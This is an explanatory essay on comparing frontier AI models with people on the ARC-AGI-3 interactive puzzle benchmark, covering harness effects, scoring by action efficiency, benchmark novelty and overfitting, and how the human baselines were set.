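# Do frontier AI models outperform people on new interactive tasks? How to compare them, and how much robustness across contexts should count

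## What the claim "the model outperforms people" contains

For decades, artificial intelligence researchers compared programs with people mostly on known games, such as chess, Go and, later, video games like Dota 2. A newer kind of test puts a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models available at a given date) into a small world whose rules it has not encountered, and compares its progress with that of people who are also seeing that world for the first time. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released such a test, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of puzzle games without instructions. For each game, the foundation had found people who could finish it, while the best frontier model at release scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

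By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model of that name, reported a score of 99.9% and included a comment from Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, that Astra had effectively matched people. But ARC Prize's own account, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two headline scores for the model on the same hidden games on the same day, 62.7% in one software setup and 99.9% in another. Only the higher score looks like parity with people, so whether Astra matches people seems to depend on software that is part of neither the model nor the game.

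### One unfamiliar game

A task is interactive (researchers also say "agentic") when the test-taker solves it through a series of actions and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Finding the fuse box in a strange house in the dark is interactive, but a written exam is not. A task is novel when the test-taker has not encountered its rules before, in training or in practice.

The foundation calls each of its games an environment, and each environment has several levels. In the environment with the code tu93, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The controls vary from game to game but are drawn from five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. No text explains what a key does, what the coloured shapes are, or what counts as winning. ARC Prize describes tu93 as a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, but a new player has to discover all of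 this. The designers keep the games' informal names private because a name could reveal the goal. At release, the models received a short prompt, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and a note on how to reply, but were not told what counted as winning.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes how the game is played. The player looks at the current state of the game, submits one action, and sees what changed. An attempt at a level ends in completion or "game over". A reset restarts the current level and counts as an action, and the player cannot return to a finished level. The game does not change while the player thinks, and only actions that reach the game are counted.

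The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial. In another game, ls20, a player pressing controls at random would win the first level one time in 355. Later levels recombine what the player has learned into harder puzzles, as *Schema* (2026) describes. For example, Astra's working files for tu93, from a separate test where it could write code, show that it wrote a maze solver first, then a program for combat, then one for the patrols. A player who reaches the end has had to explore, work out the rules, work out the goal, and plan a route to it, which are the four abilities the foundation set out to test.

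### Five blanks in the claim

The claim "the model outperforms people" is incomplete until someone specifies which tasks, people, score, harness, and range of contexts it refers to.

The tasks come first because a model can score perfectly on some of them without learning anything. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves, to show how little such a score means. Both of Astra's headline figures come from 55 private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

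"People" can mean, for example, the average individual or a panel. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that panels of people solve every task on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, while the average individual scores 60%. A model that scored 80% would therefore outperform the average individual but not a panel.

How the test is scored matters as much. Suppose a typical person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100. A test that counted completions would give the model full marks, but ARC-AGI-3's score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares action counts and gives it 1%.

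The fourth blank, the harness, is the least familiar. A language model on its own takes in text or images and produces text. To play a game, it needs a harness, the software that passes it observations, keeps its memory, offers it tools and carries out its actions. The foundation used two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable. Failing to name the harness causes confusion. After the launch, many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the first figure came from the Provider Adapter harness and the second from the Standard harness, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage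 had made the same mistake.

Without changing the underlying problem, testers can vary the harness, the wording of the prompt, the way the grid appears, the available tools and the length of the history the model must track. Together these make up the context. A result from one context is evidence about that context, and the claim that it would hold in others needs separate evidence.

One specific version of the September claim is that, on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, Astra in the Provider Adapter harness used fewer actions than the median first-time player among those who completed the level. This claim covers only one harness and is narrower than "outperforms people", but it is much easier to defend.

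### Why count actions in unfamiliar games

The design goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which François Chollet, then at Google and later a co-founder of ARC Prize, objected to treating wins over people at a known game as proof of progress in AI. We can infer a good deal about a person who plays chess well, because nobody is born knowing chess and learning it takes abilities that are useful for other things too. The same inference fails for a machine, because developers can give it skill at the game by building in knowledge or supplying endless practice.

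Chollet's extreme hypothetical is a lookup table that stores many game situations, each with a good move, and answers any new situation with the move for the nearest stored one. Such a table can handle any video game for which unlimited data exist, but it has almost no ability to cope with anything else. His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that practised Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. After OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

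So Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill over a given range of tasks. In slightly simplified notation his formula is

$$I=\underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}\Pr(C)\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

The average covers the tasks $T$ in the range. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill required and $\omega_T$ is the value the tester places on it. $C$ is a course of practice that brings the learner up to that level, and $\Pr(C)$ is its probability, so a learner that reaches the level only some of the time scores lower. $GD$ is generalization difficulty, roughly how much the test requires beyond the simplest rule that fits the practice. The denominator contains the learner's priors, $P$, and experience, $E$. $P$ is the share of a solution already present in the system at the start, and $E$ is the relevant new information it received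 while learning.

In an invented example, two learners reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.6, and each starts with priors of 0.1. One needs experience worth 0.2 and the other 0.5. Their ratios are 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1, so the first counts as twice as intelligent on this task, although they would score the same on a test of final skill.

Nobody computes this formula for a real model. Chollet thought it impractical to account fully for prior knowledge, and recommended a simpler comparison. Both parties start with similar knowledge and work on tasks they can both learn, and the tester compares how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill that is within reach of both. His first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, could do only part of that. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each puzzle typically has three pairs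 of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule, and the test-taker has two tries at applying the rule to a new grid. The puzzles are new, but the designer gives everyone the same few examples, so the test cannot show who would have needed less experience.

An interactive game removes that limit, because players have to gather the evidence themselves and each action counts as one unit of it. The number of actions they take the first time they play is then a rough proxy for $E$. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* web page gives a second reason to use interactive games, which is that fixed questions do not test exploration, memory or goal-finding.

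However, the action count used as a stand-in does not measure $P$. A frontier model starts with far more stored knowledge than any person, and Chollet's own rule was not to use such a test on systems with richer priors than it assumes. ARC-AGI-3 is instead designed to make the extra knowledge useless. Its games are restricted to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the persistence of objects, simple geometry and the idea that some things act with a purpose, and they exclude letters, numerals and conventions like green for "go". The comparison with people depends on how well this works, which is an empirical question.

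There is also disagreement about how to define intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on Chollet's paper, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence is just efficiency in acquiring skills, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. Chollet never claimed that his definition was the only correct one, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. It notes that its games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the world. These objections still leave room for a modest comparison with people. Using fewer actions than the median player means that the model learned these games from less interaction, which is informative whether or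 not it counts as intelligence.

### What a score shows about ability

Performance is what testers observe on a particular occasion, and it can understate or overstate capability, which is what the system can do. A fluent speaker of Italian may fail to answer a simple question on a crackling phone line, and a tourist who has memorised one good sentence may briefly pass for fluent.

Cognitive scientists have distinguished "competence" from "performance" since Noam Chomsky did so in 1965. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to AI, where a single success or failure does not settle whether a system has a capacity. For machine learning, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, who say that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *Just aware enough* (2026)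 describes two further conditions in their account. The circumstances must be appropriate, and the success must not be a coincidence, which excludes answers that come from memorisation or from gaming the test.

A model can fail a task for reasons other than lacking the ability in question. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of "strawberry", a word whose letters language models notoriously miscounted. A model receives text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so a wrong count is more like bad eyesight than bad reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels in a harness that kept its reasoning and compressed its history.

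Taken this way, Astra's two scores do not contradict each other. The 99.9% run is good evidence that the model can learn these games under some conditions, and a lower score under other conditions does not change that. The remaining dispute is about which conditions are appropriate. ARC Prize holds that a future general intelligence ought to manage with the Standard harness, where the model must decide what to write down. One can reply that people do not lose their train of thought after every move, so preserving the model's reasoning only removes a handicap. Both positions seem reasonable, and further tests of Astra would not settle the dispute because it is about what the word "can" should cover.

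A tester who wants to know what a model can do has to put effort into elicitation, the search for the prompt, tools and settings that get the best performance from it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't report the prompt, tools and settings used is just "a claim about a testing configuration".

People also need appropriate conditions, and unequal conditions can favor either side. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that in many studies, human participants get instructions and practice rounds while models get neither. ARC-AGI-3 gives neither to people or models. But in the test where Astra wrote its own maze solver, the model had a code interpreter, while the people in the foundation's study didn't even have a scratch pad.

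### Reliability and robustness

An AI system's reliability is how consistently it succeeds when it repeats the same task in the same context. Its robustness is how well its performance holds up when the context changes but the underlying problem stays the same. For example, a car that starts on 99 mornings out of 100 in the same garage is reliable, but it may not be robust enough to start at minus twenty degrees or high in the mountains.

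A model can be reliable without being robust, and the reverse is also possible. It might finish a game on every attempt in one harness and never in another, which would make it reliable in the first harness but not robust. Another model might finish the game on six attempts out of ten in every harness tested, which would make it robust but less reliable. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% reflects robustness, because the harness changed and the games did not. To learn how reliable Astra is, testers would have to run the same games repeatedly in the same harness.

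Chollet uses "robustness" in a slightly different sense, for the ability to handle new examples of a familiar kind of task, such as new photographs of cats for a program that has already sorted thousands. Other tests combine consistency on a fixed question with robustness to small changes in it. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* presents 544 elementary questions, including one about the colours of letters in a neon sign, to test whether models get such questions and slight variations of them right every time. A model could do badly because it errs at random on a fixed question or because a small change of wording leads it to a wrong answer. Taking a majority vote over more runs might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

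## Making tasks that are new to both people and models

A low action count shows fast learning only if the player did not already know the game, and there are several ways to know a game beforehand. Someone who walks into an escape room may have done the same room last week, which is familiarity with the exact task. She may be new to the room but know the company's habits, such as always using four-digit padlocks, which is familiarity with the format. Or she may have done many escape rooms elsewhere and so start by lifting the rug, which is familiarity with the genre.

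In ARC-AGI-3, the exact task is one game, such as tu93. The format, which all the games share, consists of a 64 by 64 grid, sixteen colours, a handful of controls, and levels that start easy and build on each other. The genre is puzzle games, which many people have played and which are described in models' training data. A designer can keep a game secret but can't make the genre new to players who already know it, and the format becomes public as soon as the test does.

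### How ARC Prize makes and checks its games

The restriction to core knowledge is meant to make genre knowledge less useful. Besides objects, simple geometry and purposeful agents, designers may use everyday physics (gravity, momentum, bouncing) and basic topology, such as the difference between inside and outside. They may not use recognisable pictures, because anyone who recognised a key would look for a lock. They must also avoid resemblance to existing video games, a rule that leaves much to their judgement.

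For resemblance among its own games the foundation has a more formal test, which it describes in *ARC-AGI-3*. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the lengths of two programs that solve games A and B, and $L_{AB}$ the length of a single program that solves both. The two games are probably too alike if

$$L_{AB}\le\tfrac{1}{2}\,(L_A+L_B)$$

The reasoning is that a joint program has to spell out shared rules only once. Suppose each game takes 200 lines to solve. The pair would fail if a joint program also took 200 lines, but it would pass if the joint program took 300, even though the two games would share half of their solutions.

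That is a lenient threshold. The shortest program that solves both games also solves each one alone, so its length, $L_{AB}$, is at least the larger of $L_A$ and $L_B$, and therefore at least their average. A pair can fail only if $L_A$ and $L_B$ are equal and one program of that length solves both games, in which case they are practically the same game. Programs that people write are longer than they need to be, so in practice the test may also catch some looser resemblances. Still, it seems better suited to filtering out duplicates than to measuring how new a game is, and it compares the foundation's games only with each other.

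A new game is also useless as a test if a player can win it by chance. So the foundation runs a program that presses controls at random, and the program must not win any level after the tutorial in runs of a million steps. A second tool maps a level as a network, with a node for each state of the game and a link for each action, and estimates the chance that a random player wins. The foundation sets the limit at 1 in 10,000. The chance for the first level of ls20 is 1 in 355, far above the limit, presumably because the designers accept some lucky wins on tutorial levels.

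A game that passes the random-play checks may still be beaten by a more informed search, though counting actions penalizes such searches. In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, the winning entry, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% on three hidden games with a small neural network that learned which actions change the picture. The foundation describes it as an informed search that relied on chance to find a winning combination.

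The foundation also keeps 110 games private, divided into two sets of 55. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which means sending those games to the companies' servers and accepting a small risk of leaks. The fully private set is for the foundation's prize competition, and only a few partners receive it. Lukas Donkers, one of the game developers, explained in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that companies could train on the private games if they leaked.

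The foundation also deliberately made the private games harder than the 25 public ones, with mechanics that overlap little with those of the public set. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, so its public set could serve as training material, whereas the public games of ARC-AGI-3 are only a demonstration. This makes tuning on the public games less useful, but outsiders also can't judge how new the private games are and have to rely on the foundation's account.

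### What secrecy does not prevent

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 store each colour in a puzzle as a digit. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained the digits but not the benchmark's name or the colour each digit stood for. In its reasoning, the model still correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. The foundation concluded that ARC data is well represented in the model.

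This is good evidence that Gemini was familiar with the format, but not that it had seen any of the private puzzles, because the colour key is also in the public material. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't solve a puzzle. The concern is that a model may have learned other things about such puzzles along with the colour key.

The foundation describes how a developer could exploit this by having a model invent and solve more puzzles of the same kind, checking the solutions automatically, training the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeating the process. After millions of puzzles, the private ones are similar to ones the model has trained on, even though nobody leaked them. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, on purpose or by accident. Chollet and colleagues call the result "knowledge-dependent overfitting". Open competitors did use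 synthetic puzzles. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the 2025 prize winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. In the same survey, they concede that when larger models score higher within one version of the benchmark, nobody can tell from the scores whether the models reason better or have had more of this training.

The foundation distinguishes two kinds of overfitting for ARC-AGI-3. Task-specific overfitting is preparing a system with knowledge of the public games and then testing it on those same games. Domain-specific overfitting is preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on similar games or writing strategies for such games into the harness. A private set of games prevents task-specific overfitting but does much less against the domain-specific kind, since practice on similar games may well help on the private ones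 too.

It is hard to predict how well such preparation transfers to other games. In one of the foundation's early trials, researchers built harnesses around three public games, and the foundation then tested the harnesses on public games that the researchers had not seen. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The foundation responds by keeping specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, though it can inspect a harness but not a company's training data.

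### A second private benchmark

Outsiders can look for domain-specific overfitting by testing the same models on similar games that developers had less reason to prepare for. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with puzzles modelled on the 2016 video game *The Witness*. The player draws a path across a grid from start to goal and submits it, and hidden rules determine which paths count. The main test has 17 private games of 20 levels each. Its headline score is RHAE over the first five levels, and the human reference comes from team members who didn't know the rules.

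An automated pipeline makes the games. For each proposed rule, it writes two independent implementations and compares them on test boards, confirms that the rule excludes some paths, and compares the rule with those already in the archive. It rejects levels that simple heuristics can solve or that random play solves more than 0.4% of the time. Ninety-seven percent of the candidate levels failed. Ning and colleagues note that these checks show that a rule differs from their other rules, but don't guarantee that it is new relative to a model's training data.

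Another of their experiments gives better evidence on whether the rules were new to the models. On eight public games, they gave models a card that stated the true rules. The score of Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, rose from 59.9 to 97.8, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 63.7 to 98.6. General advice of the same length added only about four or five points. If the models had already learned the rules, the card would have added almost nothing.

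The comparison between Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, attracted attention. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), and Opus 5 scored 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The gain on Witness was far smaller.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, official score | 1.5 | 30.2 | 28.7 |
| Witness, board as text | 22.8 | 30.6 | 7.8 |
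| Witness, board as raw grid | 11.0 | 30.3 | 19.3 |
| Witness, minimal harness similar to ARC-AGI-3's | 3.3 | 11.3 | 8.0 |

Before the paper came out, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported results from an earlier round of Witness. Opus 5 scored higher in that round (43.4), but the pattern was the same. It stated the hidden rules of a game built on common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who leads the project, said this pattern fits training on data from the genre. Opus 5 was also developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public.

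Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize was not convinced. He replied that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result on an unusual game may be a fluke. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

Kamradt seems right about the single game. The difference in overall gains is harder to dismiss, but training on lookalikes is only one of several possible explanations. In the table, Opus 4.8 lost half its score when Ning and colleagues replaced the text version of the board with the raw grid of coloured cells, which is how ARC-AGI-3 presents its games, while Opus 5 lost almost nothing. So a good part of Opus 5's gain may be skill at reading such grids. That skill could come from practice with the ARC-AGI-3 format or from better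 perception in general, and the scores are consistent with both. The scales also differ. Opus 4.8 started close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, where a squared score gives very little credit for slow solutions, so the score can rise sharply when a model gets somewhat more efficient.

Finding out what Anthropic trained on would require its records. Without them, the best substitute is probably the detailed results Kamradt asked for, covering both models on many more unfamiliar games. The Witness paper doesn't compare the two Opus models game by game.

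Training on lookalikes may still teach a model something of wider use. Ning and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 22 public games by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each level solved. Its score on the private games, whose rules it had never practised, rose from 2.1 to 5.4. On four outside tests of rule-finding, including deciphering invented codes and working out physical laws, it gained 4.1 points on average (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2). These are small effects in one small model, and an even smaller model learned nothing from the same training. But they suggest that domain-specific overfitting and real learning may happen together.

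Astra did less well on Witness than its ARC-AGI-3 scores might suggest. Each model had five runs at the 340 private levels, so it could have solved up to 1,700. Astra solved 389 (23%), and the best of the 18 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 24%. The low scores partly reflect the test's strict design. The models had no code tools in this comparison, a run ended at the first level the model failed to solve, and the later levels use larger grids. Opus 5 more than doubled its score when a harness let it write and run code, largely because its programs searched for valid paths. Still, a model that appears to match people on one set of new games can get stuck early in another.

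### Are the games new to people?

Each game in ARC Prize's study is new to the people who play it, but the genre is often familiar. Many people have spent years pressing arrow keys and dodging enemies in other games, and everyone has grown up seeing objects fall and collide.

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, tried to observe people using this knowledge. They recruited paid volunteers online and asked them to think aloud while playing three of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, with up to an hour for each. A reminder appeared on the screen after ten seconds of silence. The researchers matched the recordings with the players' moves and listed each game's mechanisms, such as "clicking a green support removes it". For each player, they noted when a mechanism first took effect and when the player first showed an understanding of it. GPT-5.6 Sol did much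 of the labelling. The researchers checked 100 of its judgements about understanding and found 97 correct.

The published data cover 144 completed games by 64 people. In 37 of them (26%), the player drew on something outside the game. One player of bp35 thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when nothing happened. But players understood a mechanism before it first took effect in only 57 (4%) of the 1,425 cases where both moments could be dated. In one of these cases, a player of tu93 guessed that the green spot was the exit and headed for it.

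Models drew on outside knowledge about as often as people did. Liu and colleagues collected published records of models playing the same games in various harnesses, and found analogies in 26 of 119 successful runs (22%). One agent compared the game lf52 to peg solitaire, and another compared ft09 to the electronic puzzle Lights Out. Models understood 7% to 11% of mechanisms before they first took effect, a higher share than people did. They may have come across the public games in training, but they may equally infer more from the opening picture or carry more over from earlier levels, and the researchers warn against reading the result as proof of memorisation. Models also write down their reasoning, while people leave much of theirs unspoken.

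This study suggests that people recognise the genre but have to discover the rules. It provides less evidence about how much the genre helps them, because Liu and colleagues analysed only completed games, which leaves out anyone whom prior experience failed to help, and did not report how much their volunteers play video games. Comparing regular players with people who hardly ever play would give a better measure of that help.

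People are not quite new to the format either. Before the real games, volunteers in the think-aloud study had a lesson on the controls and had to finish a practice game within ten minutes. In ARC Prize's sessions, participants got through about nine games in 90 minutes, so by the last one they knew that the first level is a tutorial and that later levels build on it. A model that starts every game afresh gets no such practice unless its training included some.

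People's experience is a reasonable part of the comparison if the question is whether a model can stand in for an ordinary adult. It is a problem if the question is who learns faster from the same starting point, which is closer to Chollet's question. Both sides then have an unmeasured head start, because people have lived in a physical world and models have read an enormous amount about games.

### Other ways to make new games

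Some designers change a familiar game instead of inventing a new one. *Mystery Game Puzzles*, from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model has to find the single best move in each. Epoch AI doesn't reveal which game it is, so that developers can't prepare for it. The AI company Hugging Face built a test on Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s in which one player invents a secret rule about which cards may follow which, and the others work it out by playing cards. The game is old and public, but each secret rule can be new.

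Other changes make prior knowledge a handicap. Liu and colleagues recommend more games like Mars, a 2024 test that alters terrain, character behaviour and task dependencies so that common sense gives wrong predictions. This makes having read about games less useful. It may not make the contest fairer, because a lifetime of physical experience would also mislead people, perhaps more than prior knowledge misleads models. Liu and colleagues also suggest that designers specify only how small parts behave and let players discover what the parts do in combination, so that even the designers have not written down the larger rules.

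A third approach is to keep producing games, so that a leaked or overused set can be retired. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes an open-ended evaluation based on human games, and the Witness pipeline can refresh its private set periodically. New games work well against familiarity with the exact task but less well against familiarity with the format, because games from one pipeline tend to resemble each other and a developer with a similar pipeline can produce unlimited practice material. Ning and colleagues used their pipeline to make both most of Qwen's training games and the private games used to test it.

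## Measuring the people: whose performance is the baseline

RHAE compares a model's action count on each level with a human count, so every ARC-AGI-3 score depends on which people supplied the human count. People as a group can solve 100% of the games, which is the figure ARC Prize quotes most often about them, but a typical participant did much worse.

### How ARC Prize tested people

The foundation already had online data from more than 1,200 people, who played over 3,900 games in the month after it released three preview games in July 2025. It decided not to use this data for scoring because some players may have tried a game anonymously before logging in (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Preview*, 2025).

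So the foundation tested people in person, in small groups, at a centre in San Francisco. They were members of the public of varied ages, jobs and education levels, and the foundation did not select them for skill at puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, nobody mentioned ARC Prize or AI testing to them. Each person received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved. They had one attempt at each game and could restart the current level but not return to a finished one. They got a prompt to wrap up after 20 minutes, and the attempt ended after 30.

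*ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games and played for 428 hours in total. The foundation's article on human performance gives 458 participants instead, and its later page on Astra gives "approximately 500". None of the three sources explains the difference. One guess is that the lowest figure leaves out people whose sessions the foundation excluded.

The foundation removed the sessions of a few participants who raced through the games and abandoned the harder ones, apparently to collect more of the $5 payments. It also counted a game as an attempt only if the player took more than 30 actions. This may be why the totals work out to about six attempts per person, although the average participant got through about nine games in a session. Both rules make sense in a study of what people can do when they try, but they probably also raise the solve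 rate, because they don't count the times someone quickly gave up on a game.

The pay may have affected how long people persisted. Successful attempts lasted a median of 8.1 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.9, well short of the 20-minute prompt, so many people who failed had given up rather than run out of time. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they solved, so it was reasonable to leave a hard game for an easier one. A larger bonus might have led the same people to solve more games. The bonus also didn't depend on the number of actions, so participants may have used more than they would have if each action had reduced their pay.

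### What the participants achieved

For each game, at least two of these people finished all the levels, because the foundation admitted a game to the benchmark only if two participants had done so independently. This is easy to confuse with the false claims that a typical person solves a given game and that a typical person scores 100%.

For the 25 public games, the foundation published how many people played and finished each one. The counts add up to 145 full solves in 342 plays, or 42%. More than half of the players finished in six games, exactly half did in four, and fewer than half did in the other fifteen. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 plays, and without it the overall rate is 45%.

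Most players got well into their games. The foundation counted 1,614 completed levels in the public games, about 63% of the roughly 2,540 that players could have completed. In lf52, four of the eleven players finished all ten levels and another four got stuck on the last one. But in ft09, four of the ten players finished all six levels, one got stuck on the fourth, and the other five never completed the third.

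The 42% and the 63% are not RHAE scores, because RHAE gives partial credit for unfinished games and deducts credit for extra actions. OpenAI estimated from the published gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. It didn't explain its method, and it had an interest in a low number, since the estimate appeared in a post about why its own model had scored poorly.

*Tycho* (2026), which presents a harness for ARC-AGI-3, provides a rough check on OpenAI's estimate. It ranks AI systems against 340 of the human playthroughs of the same games, first by levels completed and then by actions used. A system that scored 43.9% ranked ahead of about 53% of the human attempts, and one that scored 38.1% ranked ahead of about 40%, so the median human attempt corresponds to a score of around 43%. The median may differ from the average, and the ranking rule differs from the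 scoring rule, but OpenAI's estimate looks about right.

Nobody outside the foundation can work out how each person did across several games, because the published files don't show which playthroughs belong to the same person. The 48% is therefore presumably an average over attempts. It could result from a few people solving nearly everything and many solving little.

### Who drops out of the comparison

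The foundation used its tests on people to select games as well as to measure human performance. When too few participants solved a game, the foundation sent it back to the designer for revision. The final benchmark has 135 games, about a third of the number of candidates, though some candidates may have been earlier versions of games in the final set.

This suits the foundation's purpose of finding things that people can do and AI can't. But it makes the benchmark one-sided, because a game that none of the ten people could solve would have been excluded even if a model could solve it. ARC-AGI-3 can show that a model beats people at games people can solve, but it leaves out the games where a model's advantage might be largest.

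The two-solver rule is also fairly lenient. Suppose that only one person in ten could solve a certain game. In a panel of ten, at least two people would still solve it about 26% of the time, and the game would get in. Its recorded solve rate would then be at least 20%, twice the true figure. A fresh panel would tend to do worse on games like this one, so the 42% is probably a little high as a prediction for new players. (The panels were not always ten people, either. Most of the public games had between 11 and 15 players.)

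The other selection effect is in the action baseline, which for each level uses only the people who completed that level. Of the ten people who played ft09, eight completed the first level, seven the second, five the third and four the remaining levels, so the baseline for the last level comes from four people.

Suppose those four needed 20, 30, 40 and 90 actions (invented counts). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the baseline for an even number of completers at the slower of the middle two, here the third-fastest person's 40 actions. A model that also took 40 actions would score 100% on this level. Among the ten people, three would score 100% or slightly more, the slowest finisher would score (40/90)², or about 20%, and the other six would score nothing. The average human score would be a little over a third, even though the human baseline is 100% by definition.

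The September announcement is unclear about this. ARC Prize wrote in the summary that Astra used fewer actions than the "median tested human" on 96% of levels, but further down the page it defines the baseline as the median among players who completed the level. More than half of the players never finished the last level of ft09, so the median tested human has no action count there. The loose wording understates the model's performance here, because the median completer is harder to beat than the median participant.

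The baseline is also a composite. The third-fastest person on one level may be the slowest on the next, so possibly nobody played a whole game at the baseline's pace. Weaker players drop out, so a model is compared with a more select group on later levels than on early ones.

Critics charged soon after the release that the humans' 100% was built in, because ARC Prize had kept the games that people could solve and set the scale by the people who solved them. It then contrasted 100% for humans with less than 1% for AI. The foundation says its central claim is that people can solve the games. In an uncontrolled panel of about ten members of the public, at least two people finished each game, and typically five or more did. They had no training or instructions, so the games are within reach of ordinary people.

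The critics are right about the scale, because the foundation chose 100% as the human reference rather than measuring it. This made little difference in March, when the best model scored 0.5% and the average person would have been far ahead on any reasonable scale. The choice matters much more once models score between 40% and 100%. A model at 60% looks well short of people on a chart that shows humans at 100%, but if OpenAI's estimate is correct, it would beat the average tester on the public games.

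### From the second-best player to the median

At release, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. The Decoder reported that the foundation left out the top player to avoid basing the scale on an outlier. In April 2026, the foundation switched to the median player among those who finished, mainly to reduce the effect of luck.

It had found at least one level where players couldn't know the best route at the start, and where a wrong early choice made the minimum number of actions unreachable however well they played afterwards. For example, a level might open with two identical corridors, one of which is a dead end that adds 15 actions. If ten equally good players choose at random, there is a 99% chance that at least two choose correctly, so the second-best action count almost always comes from a lucky player. A model that reasons perfectly but picks the wrong corridor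 then looks inefficient. If all ten players complete the level and the baseline is their median, which the foundation's rule defines as the sixth-fastest, it would come from an unlucky player about 62% of the time.

How much the change matters depends on how many people completed the level:

| People who completed the level | Old baseline | New baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | second-fastest | second-fastest |
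| 4 or 5 | second-fastest | third-fastest |
| 6 or 7 | second-fastest | fourth-fastest |
| 10 | second-fastest | sixth-fastest |

In five of the public games, only two or three people completed the last level, so switching from the second-best to the median completer didn't change the baseline there. The switch had the most effect on early levels, which nearly everyone completes and which count least towards the score. This may be why the foundation found that scores rose by only about half a percentage point, for people and AI alike. Luck can still affect the baseline on the hardest levels, for example if only two people finish and both happen to choose the right corridor.

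### Which baseline supports which claim

Each way of choosing a human reference goes with a different claim about a model that beats it.

| Baseline | On ARC-AGI-3 | What a model shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | about 48% on the public games, by OpenAI's estimate | It does better than untrained people on average, counting those who fail |
| Median completer | the official baseline, set at 100% | It needs fewer actions than a typical person who succeeds |
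| Trained expert | not tested | It does better than people who have prepared for this kind of task |
| Best of a group | the fewest actions by any first-time player | It does better than everyone in that particular group |

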